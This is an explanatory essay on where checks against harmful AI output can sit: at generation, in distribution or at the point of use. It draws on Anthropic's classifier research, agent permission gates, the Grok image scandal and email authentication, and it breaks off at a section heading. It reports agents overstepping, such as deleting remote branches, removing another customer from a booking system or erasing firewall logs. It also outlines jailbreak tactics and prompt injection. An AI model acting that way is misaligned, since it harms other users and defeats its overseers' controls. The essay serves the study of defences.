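# Where to place safety checks on AI output: at generation, in distribution or at the point of use

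## The stages at which a check can sit

AI models write text, make images, draft email and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer. Some of what they produce does harm, such as a forged photograph, a message that tricks an accountant into paying a false invoice, or a command that wipes a shared folder. Output usually passes through a chain of systems run by other people before it does damage. The message to the accountant, for example, normally goes through at least one mail provider before anyone reads it. Somebody could put a check at each link in this chain. A check is any rule, classifier or person that can block, delay, label or report an item or an action. A classifier is itself a model, one that sorts items into classes, here usually "allow" and "block". Companies and lawmakers have to decide where in the chain to spend their effort, and they disagree.

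Writers on AI policy divide up the development and use of AI in different ways. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), an early study of machine-written propaganda, used four stages: building a model, getting access to it, spreading its output, and forming beliefs in an audience. A propagandist needs all four, so a defender can intervene at any of them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, lists seven groups of actors, from chip makers to end users. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, the safety engineers McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) distinguish "upstream" safety, which concerns a model's general capabilities and the controls its developer adds, from "downstream" safety, which concerns a system in the place where people use it. In their example, a humanoid robot needs limits on its force in a care home with frail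 residents, while in a factory the most important control may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff come near.

Three stages are enough to classify checks on output, as opposed to limits on who may buy chips or build models. Generation is when a model produces content or decides on an action, and it includes any filters the model's operator runs. Distribution carries the output onward through mail servers, social platforms, hosting sites, app stores and payment networks. The point of use, or consumption, is where the output takes effect, whether on a reader, on the reader's device or in a service that receives an instruction.

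Agents fit these stages less obviously than posts and emails do. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, sending email or making purchases. The model only issues a request, and ordinary software around it carries the request out. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) calls this step orchestration and treats it as the point where a bad plan begins to have real-world effects. The software that carries out the request belongs to distribution, because it handles an agent's decision roughly as a mail server handles a message.

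| Stage | Social media post | Email | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | A model writes the post or makes the image; its operator can refuse the request or filter the result | A model drafts the message; its operator can refuse or filter | The model decides what to do next; training and the operator's filters can steer or stop the decision |
| Distribution | The platform hosts and recommends the post; it can remove, label or demote it | Mail servers pass the message on; their operators can reject it, delay it or file it as spam | Software turns the decision into an executed command; it can deny the command or ask a person first |
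| Point of use | The reader, and the reader's phone or browser | The recipient, and the recipient's mail program | The file server, shop or machine that receives the command |

One company may act at several stages. Google, for example, develops models, runs a mail service and makes a browser. A single safeguard can also span several stages. A provenance label is a visible mark, hidden watermark or signed record indicating that AI made the content. The developer attaches it at generation, a platform may read it in distribution, and it works only if a reader takes notice of it.

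### A fraudulent email

Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot for a polite note in which a supplier announces new bank details. The company that operates the model has the first chance to stop it. Its filters can examine the request, the draft and perhaps the account's earlier conversations, but the company can't tell who will receive the note or whether the fraudster works for the supplier. Unless the fraudster states the purpose, the request looks like routine office work. The Institute for Law & AI similarly notes that the same capacity can produce both legitimate marketing copy and phishing emails, which impersonate a trusted sender to extract money or passwords.

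The fraudster then pastes the draft into a mail account. The sending provider can check how old the account is, how many messages it sends and where they go. The receiving provider can compare the message with others sent to its customers, check whether the sender's domain is genuine and inspect any links. Neither provider has the conversation with the chatbot, but they don't need it, because the invoice is false whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

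The recipient has different evidence. She knows whether her firm uses this supplier, and she can phone to ask about the new account. Her mail program can put a warning above the message. But she sees only one email, not the thousand like it that went to other firms. If she believes it, the bank can still hold a transfer to an account she has never paid before.

### A command that deletes a shared file

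The second case can arise without a criminal. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several similar cases. One user told Claude Code, a programming agent, to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code store. The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's.

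Suppose an employee asks an agent to tidy a project folder, and the agent decides to delete a spreadsheet that another team still uses. At generation, the model has the whole conversation and any files it has opened, but it may well lack information about who else relies on the spreadsheet. The developer can train the model to request confirmation before deleting anything. That helps in doubtful cases, but a model that has mistaken the file for the employee's own will not treat the case as doubtful.

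The command then goes to the software that executes it, where a permission gate can approve or deny the agent's action before it runs. The gate can be a person clicking "approve", a list of rules or a second model. In Claude Code's automatic gate, a classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the material the agent has read, so that neither can sway the classifier toward approval. The classifier therefore lacks some context. If the employee never named the spreadsheet, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the name in a listing or made it up.

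The file server receives an account name, a file path and an instruction to delete. The server's administrator can look up the file's owner and may keep earlier versions, but the instruction doesn't record what the employee asked for. If the agent's account has permission to delete the file, the server deletes it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes such a case. An organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the request came from outside the privileged IT group.

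An administrator can decide in advance that an agent may not delete files. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a folder setting in Cowork, the company's desktop agent, that lets the agent read and write files but not delete them, whatever its reason for trying. The setting is a small part of a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files, networks and credentials an agent can reach.

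### Four sources of harm

The reason matters a good deal for every other kind of check. Anthropic sorts the risks to its agents into misuse by users, misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside. It notes that misuse may be malicious or careless, and separating the two gives four sources of harm.

A user who intends harm can respond to a refusal by rewording the request, trying another company's model or running one of their own. An open-weight model, often called open-source, is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so its user can remove filters that a hosted service would keep in place. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of controls on models in use, treats a person who retrains a released model as a separate kind of adversary. Ansari finds that retraining removes the controls inside the model, while controls on outside platforms can persist. Checks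 nearer the victim therefore have an advantage against hostile users, because a fraudster who switches chatbots still has to get a message into the accountant's inbox.

Careless users are easier to handle, because they would accept a correction. They run a destructive command they do not understand, or switch off a safeguard that annoys them. A question at the right moment may be enough to stop them, and Díaz and colleagues want explicit human confirmation before an agent deletes large amounts of data or changes security settings. But a careless person may also answer the question carelessly.

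Harm can also come from a third party. In a prompt injection, an attacker tries to redirect an agent by hiding instructions in material it will read. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email whose text persuades an email-monitoring agent to download malicious software. Screening the user's request doesn't help, because the request is innocent. Checks are useful on the incoming material, at the gate that compares each action with what the user wanted, and in the limits on what a hijacked agent could access.

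Lastly, the model may err or overstep without any hostile actor being involved. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited an ABC News report of 10 August about an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. Its user had asked for a booking, which no filter on requests would have stopped. The rule about booking periods was the gym's, so the gym's own system was the natural place to enforce it. A worse case on Anthropic's list is the misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. A developer can hardly rely on such a model to check itself, which favours checks outside the model.

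### How checks fail, and when they act

A check's false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks. Its false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of harmful items that it lets through. Engineers can usually lower one only by raising the other. When Anthropic tested Claude Code's automatic gate in early 2026, a quick first filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless commands and missed 6.6% of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Adding a slower second check of whatever the filter had flagged cut the false positive rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The test included only 52 cases of overstepping, so the miss rates are rough.

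An operator can't work out from these two numbers alone what proportion of the blocked items were harmful, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful before any check. When harm is rare, even an accurate check may block mostly harmless items.

Even a check that rarely misses harmful output does little good if wrongdoers can avoid the stage where it sits. A chokepoint is a stage that most harmful traffic must pass through and that has few substitutes. The clearest example in the Institute for Law & AI's primer is far upstream, in chip making, where one company, ASML, supplies all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the leading factories use. Text generation is not a chokepoint now that capable open-weight models are in circulation. But engineers can build a chokepoint inside a single organisation by sending every agent action through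 one gate, as Google does with what Díaz and colleagues call policy engines.

Checks also differ in timing. Some block an item before it does harm, and others detect harm afterwards so that someone can undo or punish it. The Institute for Law & AI considers prevention more valuable where harm is hard to reverse, but warns that it requires prediction and tends to block harmless items too. Responding afterwards lets people learn from real cases, but only after someone has been harmed. Detection may be enough for the deleted spreadsheet if the server keeps old versions, but the money for the invoice may be gone by the evening.

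Detection also needs a trustworthy record. The agent that cleaned up the firewall logs destroyed such a record, and the Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to isolate agents so that they cannot write to logs. Even an intact log may not reveal a problem. Anthropic observes that after planted instructions have led an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request.

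The last distinction is between a fixed rule and a probabilistic judgement. Díaz and colleagues give the example of a spending limit under which the system blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user about purchases between $100 and $500. The same purchase always gets the same answer, and engineers can test the rule in advance. But a fixed rule works badly for email sent after reading a document, because the user may have asked for a summary to go to a colleague, or an attacker may be stealing the contents. A classifier can take that context into account, but it can also be fooled, and its failures are harder to foresee.

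In practice, a check can combine fixed rules with judgement. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "hard denies", actions that the classifier is never supposed to approve, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. The prohibition is fixed, but the classifier must still judge whether a particular command falls under it.

### Four positions on placement

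Checks at generation are meant to stop harmful output before it exists anywhere else. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists training models to refuse, running classifiers on requests and answers, and restricting who can use a model. Checks in distribution rely on mail providers and platforms, which handle harmful traffic whether a model or a person produced it. The Institute for Law & AI regards these intermediaries as the last major chokepoint before harm occurs. The case for checks at the point of use, made in an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, is that harm arises from the way models, people and organisations interact, so preventing it takes expertise that model developers often lack. An earlier form of this reasoning is the end-to-end argument about network design. Anthropic's engineers argue for limiting what an agent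 can reach before trying to steer what it does, because any probabilistic defence will sometimes fail.

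## The case for checking at generation

A few companies run the most capable models, but the models' output can spread through millions of inboxes, posts, printouts and private conversations. A filter at the model covers all of those uses, including ones that nobody has anticipated, and the operator can update it for every user at once. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also places responsibility with developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that whether someone can misuse a system to build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and on how they test them.

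The argument is strongest for content that is harmful in itself. A false invoice does damage only when somebody believes it, so a mail provider or the accountant still has a chance to stop it. Working instructions for a chemical weapon are dangerous as soon as the wrong person has them, and that person may well be the one who asked. No mail server or social platform stands between the model and the requester, so the next chance to intervene may come only when the person tries to buy materials. Sexual images of children are similar, because making them is already a harm and nobody can reliably recall the copies.

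These arguments hold only if few generators can produce the content in question. Open-weight models have made that untrue for ordinary text, so the developers' case now applies mainly to content that requires abilities only hosted models have. The main objection to relying on operators is that they often lack the context to tell a harmful request from a legitimate one.

Developers combine several measures, which GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) sorts into five kinds: filtering the training data, training the finished model further, monitoring its use, controlling who has access, and testing it before release.

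### Training a model to refuse

After its first round of training, a language model has broad abilities but no built-in rules about using them. Developers then train it further to change how it responds. The Frontier Model Forum describes the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests and the answers they want, some of which are refusals, and train the model to imitate those answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to maximise a reward based on their preferences. In a newer variant, another model does much of the comparing, using a set of written principles.

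Refusal training needs no extra software when the model is in use, and it lets the model do more than block a request, such as answer the harmless part of a question or ask what the user has in mind. But the Forum acknowledges that current methods change surface behaviour and leave the underlying abilities in place. Models that refuse a direct request may comply when a user rewords it, breaks it into steps or puts it in another setting. Retraining a released model on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to remove its refusals. Refusal training also leaves the decision to the same model that an attacker is trying to manipulate.

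### Classifiers on requests and answers

A separate classifier is less prone to this weakness, because persuading the model does not automatically persuade the classifier. An input classifier checks the request before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

Anthropic's system is the best-documented of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company turns rules into training data. Staff write a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They use it to generate large numbers of synthetic requests and answers of both kinds, add altered versions of these examples and a large pool of harmless material, and train the classifiers on the result. When a new threat appears, staff can change the rules and generate new examples, which is much quicker than waiting for real attacks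 to accumulate.

Anthropic tested a prototype by inviting outsiders to break it, a practice known as red-teaming. According to Neuronfeed, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with rewards of up to $15,000. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. Nobody found a strategy that worked on all ten questions.

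However, that prototype was impractical because it refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. Anthropic's announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) presented a revised version that increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. At first, the evidence that this version was about as robust came from synthetic tests, in which the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%. People did better in a later public contest, where Anthropic reports that participants found one universal jailbreak. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

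### The successor system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses two weaknesses in the older design. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through a long, otherwise innocent text. Others had the model disguise its answer so that an output classifier without access to the question missed the harm. The paper introduces an "exchange classifier", which judges each part of the answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but used 50% more compute than the pair of classifiers it replaced.

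To bring the cost down, they first added a cheap screening stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to the stronger classifier. OpenAI also uses two tiers, but its first tier sorts by topic, for example by whether a conversation concerns biology, whereas Anthropic's looks for signs of an attack. The final version replaces the cheap screening model with a linear probe, a small formula applied to the main model's own internal calculations. For each token, or fragment of a word, the probe computes

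*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

where *a* is the list of numbers inside the model at that moment, *w* and *b* are values learned in training, and σ converts the sum into a probability of harm between 0 and 1. During training the researchers averaged the sum over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not condemn a whole answer. Because the main model has already done most of the work, the probe is nearly free. In the researchers' worked example it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with some 8 billion for a small separate model.

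If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two raw scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. In a month-long trial, about 5.5% of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the classifier.

In the red-teaming, participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. A language model graded each answer against a list of criteria. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as one from an unguarded model. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced harmful answers to more than five of the questions.

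| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The three newer designs together had eight vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the older design's rate. These counts are too small to rank the newer designs against one another. The final system had one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, which is hardly evidence of an advance, since the two-stage system's rate would have produced one or two in the same number of attempts. The researchers also changed the rewards and the questions between rounds.

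Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying. The contest on the two-stage system had not produced one either, but experts outside the contest found some with a lot of effort and automated tools. Paid volunteers' failure to find one is therefore weaker evidence that a system would withstand a well-funded attacker.

Even a successful attack may leave the attacker with a less capable model. When the researchers applied two attacks of this general type to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The gap between the two results suggests that a more skilful attacker could preserve more of the model's accuracy.

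The saving in computing is large. If the older overhead of 23.7% still applied, the new system would add less than 1% to the computing needed to run a model. The improvement in refusals is easier to overstate. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, with the 0.38% that Anthropic published in 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests in real traffic. Some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, so the share of requests wrongly refused is lower than these figures.

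Later in 2026 Anthropic had to both tighten and loosen its classifiers. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported in July that a new classifier in Claude Fable 5 blocked, in over 99% of cases, a jailbreak that had prompted the US government to impose export controls. The repair shows the advantage of a central check, since one change applied to every user of the hosted model, but the figure covers only an attack that Anthropic already knew about. In August the company loosened the same model's biology safeguards, cutting the number of blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Refusals can fall heavily on one profession even when the refusal rate across all traffic is low.

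Testing has also become more automated. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* set the goal of an internal method that would find at least as many serious jailbreaks as the hundreds of participants in its contests combined. In October 2026 the company said it had met the goal, after comparing an automated system with contests it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September.

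### Reviewing accounts over time

A user can split a harmful project into many requests that each look ordinary. Operators therefore also review past conversations and account histories, and they can suspend an account even when no single message would have justified a refusal.

Running a powerful classifier on every conversation takes a lot of computation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes less, which Anthropic has used since June. After each reply, software adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. Claude returns a verdict on whether the request may be harmful, the type of harm, a priority for human review, a note on whether it refused, and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation.

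On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. Because these rates are measured against another classifier, they don't account for harm that both missed. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, 100,000 conversations would yield 78 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. That would be too many false flags for automatic blocking, but reasonable for choosing which conversations to examine more closely. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

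Anthropic makes some of what it finds public. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a company report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, involving users such as spyware vendors and state-backed propagandists. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new, so we can't use them to estimate how common misuse is or how much of it goes unnoticed.

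Account review has two limits. A user can open many accounts, which Ansari lists among the threats to controls on models in use. Review also requires stored conversations, and some business customers pay for a service in which Anthropic doesn't store them. The company has built a tool for these customers that looks for misuse spread across many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud. In *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, Kovacs (2026) reported in November that the tool had entered public testing.

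### Wider access for verified users

Some requests remain ambiguous no matter how much of the conversation the operator keeps. In one case in Ortutay's article, a user asked for help with a grant application for research that would alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus to spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's systems blocked the request. But scientists do write grant applications about dangerous viruses, and even after the August changes, Fable 5 still barred work in virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons.

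Developers can relax the filters for people whose identity and purpose they have checked. These checks give the operator information about the person that it can't get from the text. The Frontier Model Forum lists user verification and tiered access among its members' common measures, along with staged release, in which a small group gets a model first. Ansari compares such schemes to the identity checks that banks carry out. The schemes are harder to apply to everyday use of a model than to the rental of a large computing cluster, because requests to a model are small and numerous and often come from other software.

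Anthropic's experience with its contractors shows how such an exemption can go wrong. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that from May 2025 to April 2026 the company's biological weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, often with weak screening, and Anthropic conceded that a malicious person could probably have been hired. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody received an alert.

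Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything people had typed during those eleven months. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. The search found little, but throughout that time the company had relied on the honesty of people it had not vetted itself.

### Grok and the images of real people

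The contractor platforms were an oversight. A more public failure came from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned the social network X and had set weak limits on Grok from the start. From late December 2025, X users replied to photographs of real people, mostly women, and asked Grok to undress them. Grok's account publicly posted altered versions showing them in bikinis, underwear or sexual poses. Some of the images depicted children.

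On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. This made users easier to identify, but anyone who paid could still generate sexualised images, and the separate Grok app still worked without a subscription. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also promised to block the generation of such images where they are illegal. Reporters who tested the separate app afterwards could still obtain sexualised images of real people.

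The company had enough context to prevent this failure. It had the photograph and a request to undress the person in it, and it could have refused all such requests without investigating anybody's motives. The model ran on the company's own servers, so no weights had to be recalled. Once the company decided to act, it could change what Grok's account did for every user of X, while victims and other platforms could only try to track down copies. But it made that decision after weeks of public pressure, and the new rule did not cover every way of using the model. The company also controlled the platform that distributed the pictures, so the victims could not count on an independent second check there.

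### Anthropic's pause in releases

In late November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The company had also delayed full internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

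A developer that holds back a finished product on these grounds must think that later checks would not make up for a weak filter. That fits the weapons case, where there may be no later checks. The pause is also a reason for caution about the January results, in which the final system of Cunningham and colleagues did well on eight questions about weapons of mass destruction, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the underlying model. A successful attack on a stronger model gives the attacker more help, so a miss rate that was acceptable for one model may be too high for the next.

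Checks at generation also depend on the developer's restraint. Amodei describes the delays as costly and hopes competitors will copy such practices, but a competitor with weaker classifiers can still release its model.

The pause on releases is separate from another delay that Amodei announced in the same essay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and to secure its weights, the trained parameters that make it work. Securing the weights matters for classifiers too, because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the classifiers.

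## The case for checking in transit: what email filtering shows

A fraudster who runs an unfiltered model on their own computer still has to send the emails it writes through other people's mail servers. Email is a good test of how well checks in transit work, because providers have filtered it for decades, handle billions of messages a day and face opponents who adapt.

### From the sender's provider to the inbox

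The fraudster's own mail provider is the first to handle the fake supplier's email to the accountant. Providers commonly cap the number of messages an account can send in a day and suspend accounts whose volume suddenly jumps. This hampers bulk spammers, but someone writing to ten firms stays well under any cap. Spammers also use other people's accounts. In early 2026, 33% of commercial spam came through compromised accounts, according to figures from the security company VIPRE reported in TechRadar's *Nearly two thirds of spam came from US-based infrastructure*.

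The message then goes to the accountant's provider. The receiving server has the numerical address of the connecting machine before it reads any of the message. It can look up that address in lists of known spam sources and in its own records, and refuse the connection if the address has a bad history. A fraudster can get around this check by using a large commercial mail service, whose good reputation comes from its honest customers.

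Three authentication checks follow, all using records that a domain's owner publishes in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory.

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) is a list of the servers that may send mail for a domain. The receiving server checks whether the connecting machine is on the list. It takes the domain from a return address that readers don't normally see, and that domain may differ from the one in the "From" line.

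With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs a message with a secret key, and the receiving server verifies the signature with a public key from the signing domain's DNS record. A valid signature shows that someone with the domain's secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since.

DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires the domain in the "From" line, which the reader sees, to match a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. The domain's owner also publishes a policy for messages that fail: take no action, treat them as suspicious, or reject them.

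Suppose the fraudster forges the supplier's exact address. The message could still pass SPF if the hidden return address uses a domain the fraudster controls, but it would fail DMARC because the two domains don't match. Whether it is then blocked depends partly on the supplier's DMARC policy. Under "reject", the accountant should never receive the message, but under "none", the supplier isn't asking the receiving server to block anything. Valimail, which sells authentication services, says in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* that most email marketers chose "none" in their rush to meet new rules in 2024, and that criminals look for domains with that policy.

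The fraudster can more easily register a domain one letter away from the supplier's and set up all three records correctly. Authentication shows which domain is responsible for a message, but not whether the people behind the domain are honest or whether the person using a genuine account is its owner.

Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) describes a campaign on 1 June that shows authentication can fail to stop fraud. In under three hours, one sender reached more than 67,000 people at over 42,000 organisations, almost all in the United States. Some messages impersonated sales executives and asked for lists of customers' unpaid bills, while others impersonated a chief executive or president and asked the payroll office to redirect a salary. The sender used Amazon's bulk mail service and a properly configured Slovak domain, so the messages passed SPF and DKIM authentication checks.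 They contained no malicious link or attachment because the sender only wanted a reply.

After authentication, a content classifier examines the wording, links and attachments and compares the message with known spam. The provider can then deliver the message, file it as spam, reject it or delay it for closer inspection. Google said that Gmail delayed fewer than 0.05% of messages in this way, according to an older ITPro article, *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning*. But an opening message may contain almost nothing to classify. In business email compromise, a type of fraud, the sender poses as a colleague or business partner. Microsoft found that 87–92% of first messages in these scams in the spring of 2026 were generic openers such as "Are you at your desk?" Only 3–8% asked outright for money or documents.

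The last check is the recipient, who can report the message as spam. Reports lower the sender's reputation and give the provider new examples for its classifier, so one person's complaint can protect others, though it comes too late for anyone who has already paid a scammer. Wen (2024) wrote in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that a language model Google had trained on spam, phishing and malware was reviewing 1,000 times more user reports a day than before and blocked 20% more spam.

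### Why most filtering happens at the receiving end

The sender's provider could stop the message earlier, but its customer is the sender. The receiving provider works for the person who would be harmed, and people will leave a mail service that lets fraud fill their inbox. A receiving provider can also act alone, whereas limits on outgoing mail work well only if nearly every provider enforces them, since spammers can move to one that doesn't.

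The receiver's other advantage is that it can compare mail from many senders to many recipients. The June campaign averaged fewer than two recipients per organisation, so any one firm would have seen only one or two odd requests. A provider serving thousands of those firms could find the same template arriving from the same source within minutes.

Large receivers can make rules for senders. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends close to 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. A domain that does so once keeps the status permanently. Since February 2024, Google has required bulk senders to set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC, though a DMARC policy of "none" is enough. They must also let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click.

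Google tells bulk senders to keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.1% and never to let it reach 0.3%. For a sender of 5,000 messages a day, 0.3% is 15 complaints. Delivery gets worse as complaints rise, though exceeding the limit does not trigger automatic rejection. A sender above 0.3% also can't get Google's help with delivery problems until it has stayed below that rate for seven days in a row. Authentication failures have more direct consequences, since Google may slow the messages down, file them as spam or reject them. It stepped up enforcement in November 2025. Google sends a rejected sender a code stating the reason, so an honest company can fix its settings.

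The rules apply only to mail sent to personal Gmail accounts, so an accountant whose firm uses Google Workspace, the company's service for organisations, would not benefit from them directly.

Relying on a few large receivers also means one failure affects many people. TechRepublic's *Gmail Spam Filter Breakdown Affects 1.8B Users* reported such a failure about two months after the November change.

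### What Gmail's figures measure

Kumaran (2023) wrote in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. Wen repeated the percentage in December 2024. If both of Kumaran's numbers are right, up to about 15 million unwanted messages still get through each day. Google does not explain how it counts harmful messages that neither its filters nor its users recognise.

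The combined percentage is also a poor measure of how well Gmail stops fraud. Google's undated page *Every product, safer in all kinds of ways* puts blocked phishing attempts at more than 120 million a day, which is less than 1% of the 15 billion. Gmail could miss a tenth of phishing and still report 99.9% overall, as long as it caught nearly all ordinary spam.

Mail filters have an advantage over filters on a model's answers because much of what they block is unwanted. According to ITPro, Google said that 50–70% of the messages Gmail received were spam. If half of all messages were spam, and a filter caught nearly all of it while wrongly blocking 1% of harmless mail, about 99% of what it blocked would be spam. Anthropic's self-assessment method also has a 1% false positive rate, but most of its flags would be wrong if harmful conversations are rare.

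Kumaran wrote that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users fell by 75% after Google began requiring some form of authentication in 2022. Valimail, citing figures Google gave to *Forbes*, reports a 65% fall under the 2024 rules, or 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages that year. These are large changes in how companies send mail, but they don't measure how much fraud the rules prevented, because the fall includes honest senders who fixed their settings and criminals who learned to authenticate. Wen's figure is a closer measure of harm. Users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier, but Google had introduced several new defences by then, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from authentication.

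### Click Trajectories

By 2011, filtering had changed how spammers worked without putting them out of business. Address blocklists and the closure of badly configured mail servers had pushed them toward webmail accounts and botnets (networks of hijacked computers). In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues therefore studied what happens after delivery, looking for the stage of the business where spammers had the fewest alternatives and would pay the most to switch.

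Most spammers at the time advertised online shops for a commission, typically 30–50% of each sale. "Affiliate programs" ran the shops, handled payment and shipping, and paid the commission. One message in the study came from a botnet and advertised Viagra. Its link used a domain from a Russian registrar (a company that sells domain names), a name server in China and a web server in Brazil. The payment page was in Turkey, the shop's bank was in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived ten days later from Chennai, India.

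The researchers collected almost a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010. Their software visited sites covering 98% of those links, grouped similar pages and identified shops selling medicines, counterfeit luxury goods or pirated software. The shops belonged to 45 affiliate programs, which used 69,002 domains.

The researchers then attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards, using a different card each time so that they could trace every payment to the bank that received it. Banks authorised 76 of the purchases, and 56 were completed. All but seven of those 56 orders arrived. Only 13 banks handled the 76 authorised payments.

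| What the seller needs | How concentrated it was | Cost of a replacement in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One Russian registrar had almost 40% of the advertised domains | Under $1 in bulk |
| Web hosting | The largest host in the study had just over 10% of the web servers | From $5 per thousand hijacked computers, or $30 a month for hosting |
| Bank account for card payments | Three banks served over 95% of the advertised goods | Days or weeks of checks, with part of the revenue held back |

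The 95% is weighted by how much spam advertised each shop, not by sales, which the researchers could not measure. They also assumed that all shops in a program used the same banks, and their purchases supported this with two exceptions. Over another four months of purchases, they saw many programs change banks, but only one new bank appeared.

Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse certain kinds of payment to the banks that served these shops. A few test purchases would keep the list of banks current. Issuers could update it faster than sellers could open new accounts, which the researchers considered a rare advantage over spammers.

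### What happened when sellers lost their accounts

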